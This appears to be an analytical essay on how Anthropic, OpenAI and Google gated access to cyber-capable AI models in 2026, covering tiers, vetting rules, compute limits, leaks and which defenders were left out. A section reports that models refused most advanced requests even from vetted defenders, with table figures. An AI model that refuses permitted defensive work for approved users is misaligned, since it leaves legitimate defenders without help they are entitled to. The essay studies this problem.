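| First Glasswing members | Mythos Preview | 7 April or earlier |
| About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview | June |
| The public | Fable 5, with filters | 9 June, then again from 1 July |
| Anthropic's business customers | Results of Mythos 5 scans | 21 August |
| Anyone, including criminals | GLM-5.3 weights | Late August |
| Other verified defenders | Mythos 5.1 | 6 October |

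Defenders in the last row could first apply for Mythos six months after the announcement, more than a month after attackers could download GLM-5.3. But they got a stronger model than the attackers had, since Mythos 5.1 succeeded Mythos 5, which was already well ahead of GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. Until applications opened, only some vetted American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

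### What applicants have to prove

The October programme replaced both Glasswing and an older scheme that relaxed the filters on weaker Claude models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the new programme's rules, which differ a good deal between the three tiers.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
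| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Most maintainers can easily meet these requirements. The Red Team tier requires much more, including background checks and devices the organisation controls. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Decisions on this tier are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

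Anthropic requires almost everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A security firm also needs separate approval to use the model on a client's behalf. Its staff can run the model and give the client reviewed results, but the firm cannot yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model.

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic vets each organisation together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

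### OpenAI started wider and became stricter

OpenAI took a different approach at first. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused fewer requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company wanted to focus more on verifying users and less on limiting what the models could do. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

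In August OpenAI divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for exploit work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that approved individuals can join either level, so an independent researcher who writes exploits could get access that Anthropic's rules do not offer.

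OpenAI held more back as its models improved. In August it delayed its general model Astra, which had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the version released in September did not give everyone the same hacking abilities.

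OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but only to a small group of approved Red customers, with the rest due to get it over the following weeks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous general model. Given that increase, it seems reasonable to let organisations that maintain browsers and operating systems have the model a few weeks early, and the delay does little harm to other Red customers.

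Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails. A defender rejected by one company can therefore try two others.

### The defenders left outside

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) welcomes the head start but argues that it mainly protects companies that can afford expensive contracts. He says the volunteers who maintain the underlying open-source code still have to cope with what automated tools find.

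This was a fair description of Mythos for most of 2026, though from the start maintainers could apply to Anthropic for access through a separate open-source programme. Money is now less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for a share, without guaranteeing funding or access. But volunteers still have limited time, so a project with a long queue may gain more from ready-made patches, like those OpenAI's system proposed for Linux, than from credits.

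Hospitals, which rely on their suppliers for fixes, can also benefit if a security supplier has access to the model. In June, OpenAI began letting approved suppliers use a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Their customers therefore got some of the benefit two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A hospital whose appointment system comes from a small local company benefits much less, because the companies in these programmes might never look at that system's code.

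Operators of critical equipment may need people on site. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends engineers as well as models to those who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It suits critical organisations that have few specialists. If it had started in April, they could have used the whole head start.

Foreign governments depend on American permission for access to these models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos access in June. Ten days after Anthropic expanded the program, the Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5. Fixes to Windows or Linux protect a foreign ministry as well as an American one, but they don't fix flaws in a national tax system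 that only its own government can scan. Governments can apply to OpenAI through a separate route, but an ally that wants guaranteed access would have to build its own model or keep a downloaded open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### When the model refuses a defender

Many defenders reported high refusal rates from the leading models last summer, and The Next Web calls refusals the security sector's "standing complaint". OpenAI measured the problem by asking its models to do advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login.

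| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here because it removes the outer filters, but OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. A defender who passed the first round of checks would still have been unable to use the model for this kind of work. Even the specialised model from the spring refused or failed more than four in ten requests from people OpenAI had already approved.

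OpenAI chose requests near the dangerous end of the range, so these figures don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary defensive work. One request was for a complete tool to get past a Mac's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. A tester might have a good reason to want that, but someone who steals accounts would want it too, so refusing an anonymous user seems right.

The ordinary model may be enough for finding flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A maintainer with Blue access therefore has a good tool for finding and describing flaws, but lacks help with the most aggressive ways of proving them.

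Professional testers lose more. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI picked that testimonial for its announcement, so it probably describes one of the better results.

Vetting reduces wrongful refusals but hasn't ended them. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block work their tier allows.

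### Computing power and stolen logins

Large models need scarce chips, so a developer can serve only so many users at once. In April 2026 the White House objected to a plan to add about 70 companies to Glasswing, partly because of limited computing capacity. But by early June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic was adding more than twice that number.

The shortage of chips is also a reason against immediate release. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Mozilla and the Linux developers would have had to share chips with every other customer. With vetted access, an AI developer can put the most important scans first. By autumn, a shortage of staff may have been the larger constraint, since Anthropic was behind on both vetting applicants for its Red Team tier and checking the flaws its models had found.

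Access can also leak. Outsiders used Mythos Preview without authorisation, and Albergotti reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Each new member adds employees whose logins attackers could steal, so a programme with thousands of members will leak more often than one with 50.

The developers have responded with stricter rules for accounts. Since 1 September OpenAI has required a physical security key for every individual Daybreak account. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers, and from 15 December even its lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins. These measures make theft harder, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

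A stolen login does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can monitor the thief's requests and close the account. It also gives the model to only one group of attackers, while an unfiltered public release would give it to all of them. Leaks are therefore a poor argument for releasing the model to everybody, though they make vetted access less useful against capable spies and are a reason to guard the programmes well.

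### Does selection follow risk or revenue?

The first Glasswing list looks a lot like a list of Anthropic's business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Mythos Preview to members through their cloud services, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Early access could also have helped CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks against competitors that were left out. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest. Shao reports that the company sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that its new chief revenue officer has a background in cybersecurity software.

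A neutral committee would probably have chosen many of the same companies, though. An attack on Windows, iOS or Amazon's data centres would harm more people than an attack on almost anything else, and these firms have the staff to act on what the model finds. The Linux Foundation was also on the list, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The commercial influence is easier to see in August, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5 scans to customers on its Enterprise plan. A hospital supplier on a cheaper plan had to wait, even if many patients depended on its software. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such large security projects. That body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

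### Did anyone suffer from being left out?

No one appears to have documented an attack in 2026 that succeeded because a defender was refused a model. Such a case would be hard to prove, since one would have to show that the victim or its supplier would have found the flaw in time with the model. The best-known victims were hacked for other reasons. The organisations hacked through PaperCut, for example, needed to install an existing fix sooner.

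The uneven results of the head start are better documented. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, while Anthropic's scanning of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. Partners may count flaws differently, and they have far more code. But the difference is so large that most of the discoveries must have come from inside member organisations, whose products happened to be checked first. In October Anthropic wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

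Vetted access clearly protects companies that write widely used software and can fix it themselves, along with customers who install the fixes promptly. It also protects Firefox users who have never heard of Glasswing. Access alone changes little for a volunteer maintainer.

The restricted release of Mythos came closest to withholding it entirely for skilled defenders who had not been admitted to any access programme: independent researchers, small testing firms, and makers of specialised software with their own programmers. They could use Fable 5 from June, but its filters blocked much of the work they needed it for. If they waited six months for Mythos and then took four to fix their software, while criminals had an equivalent model at month 5, they were exposed for five months, compared with four under immediate release. OpenAI's programme could shorten that exposure for anyone it approved,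 since its models were a partial substitute. Defenders lost most if they had the skill to use Mythos but no access to OpenAI's cyber models, and their code was not something any Glasswing member had a reason to check.
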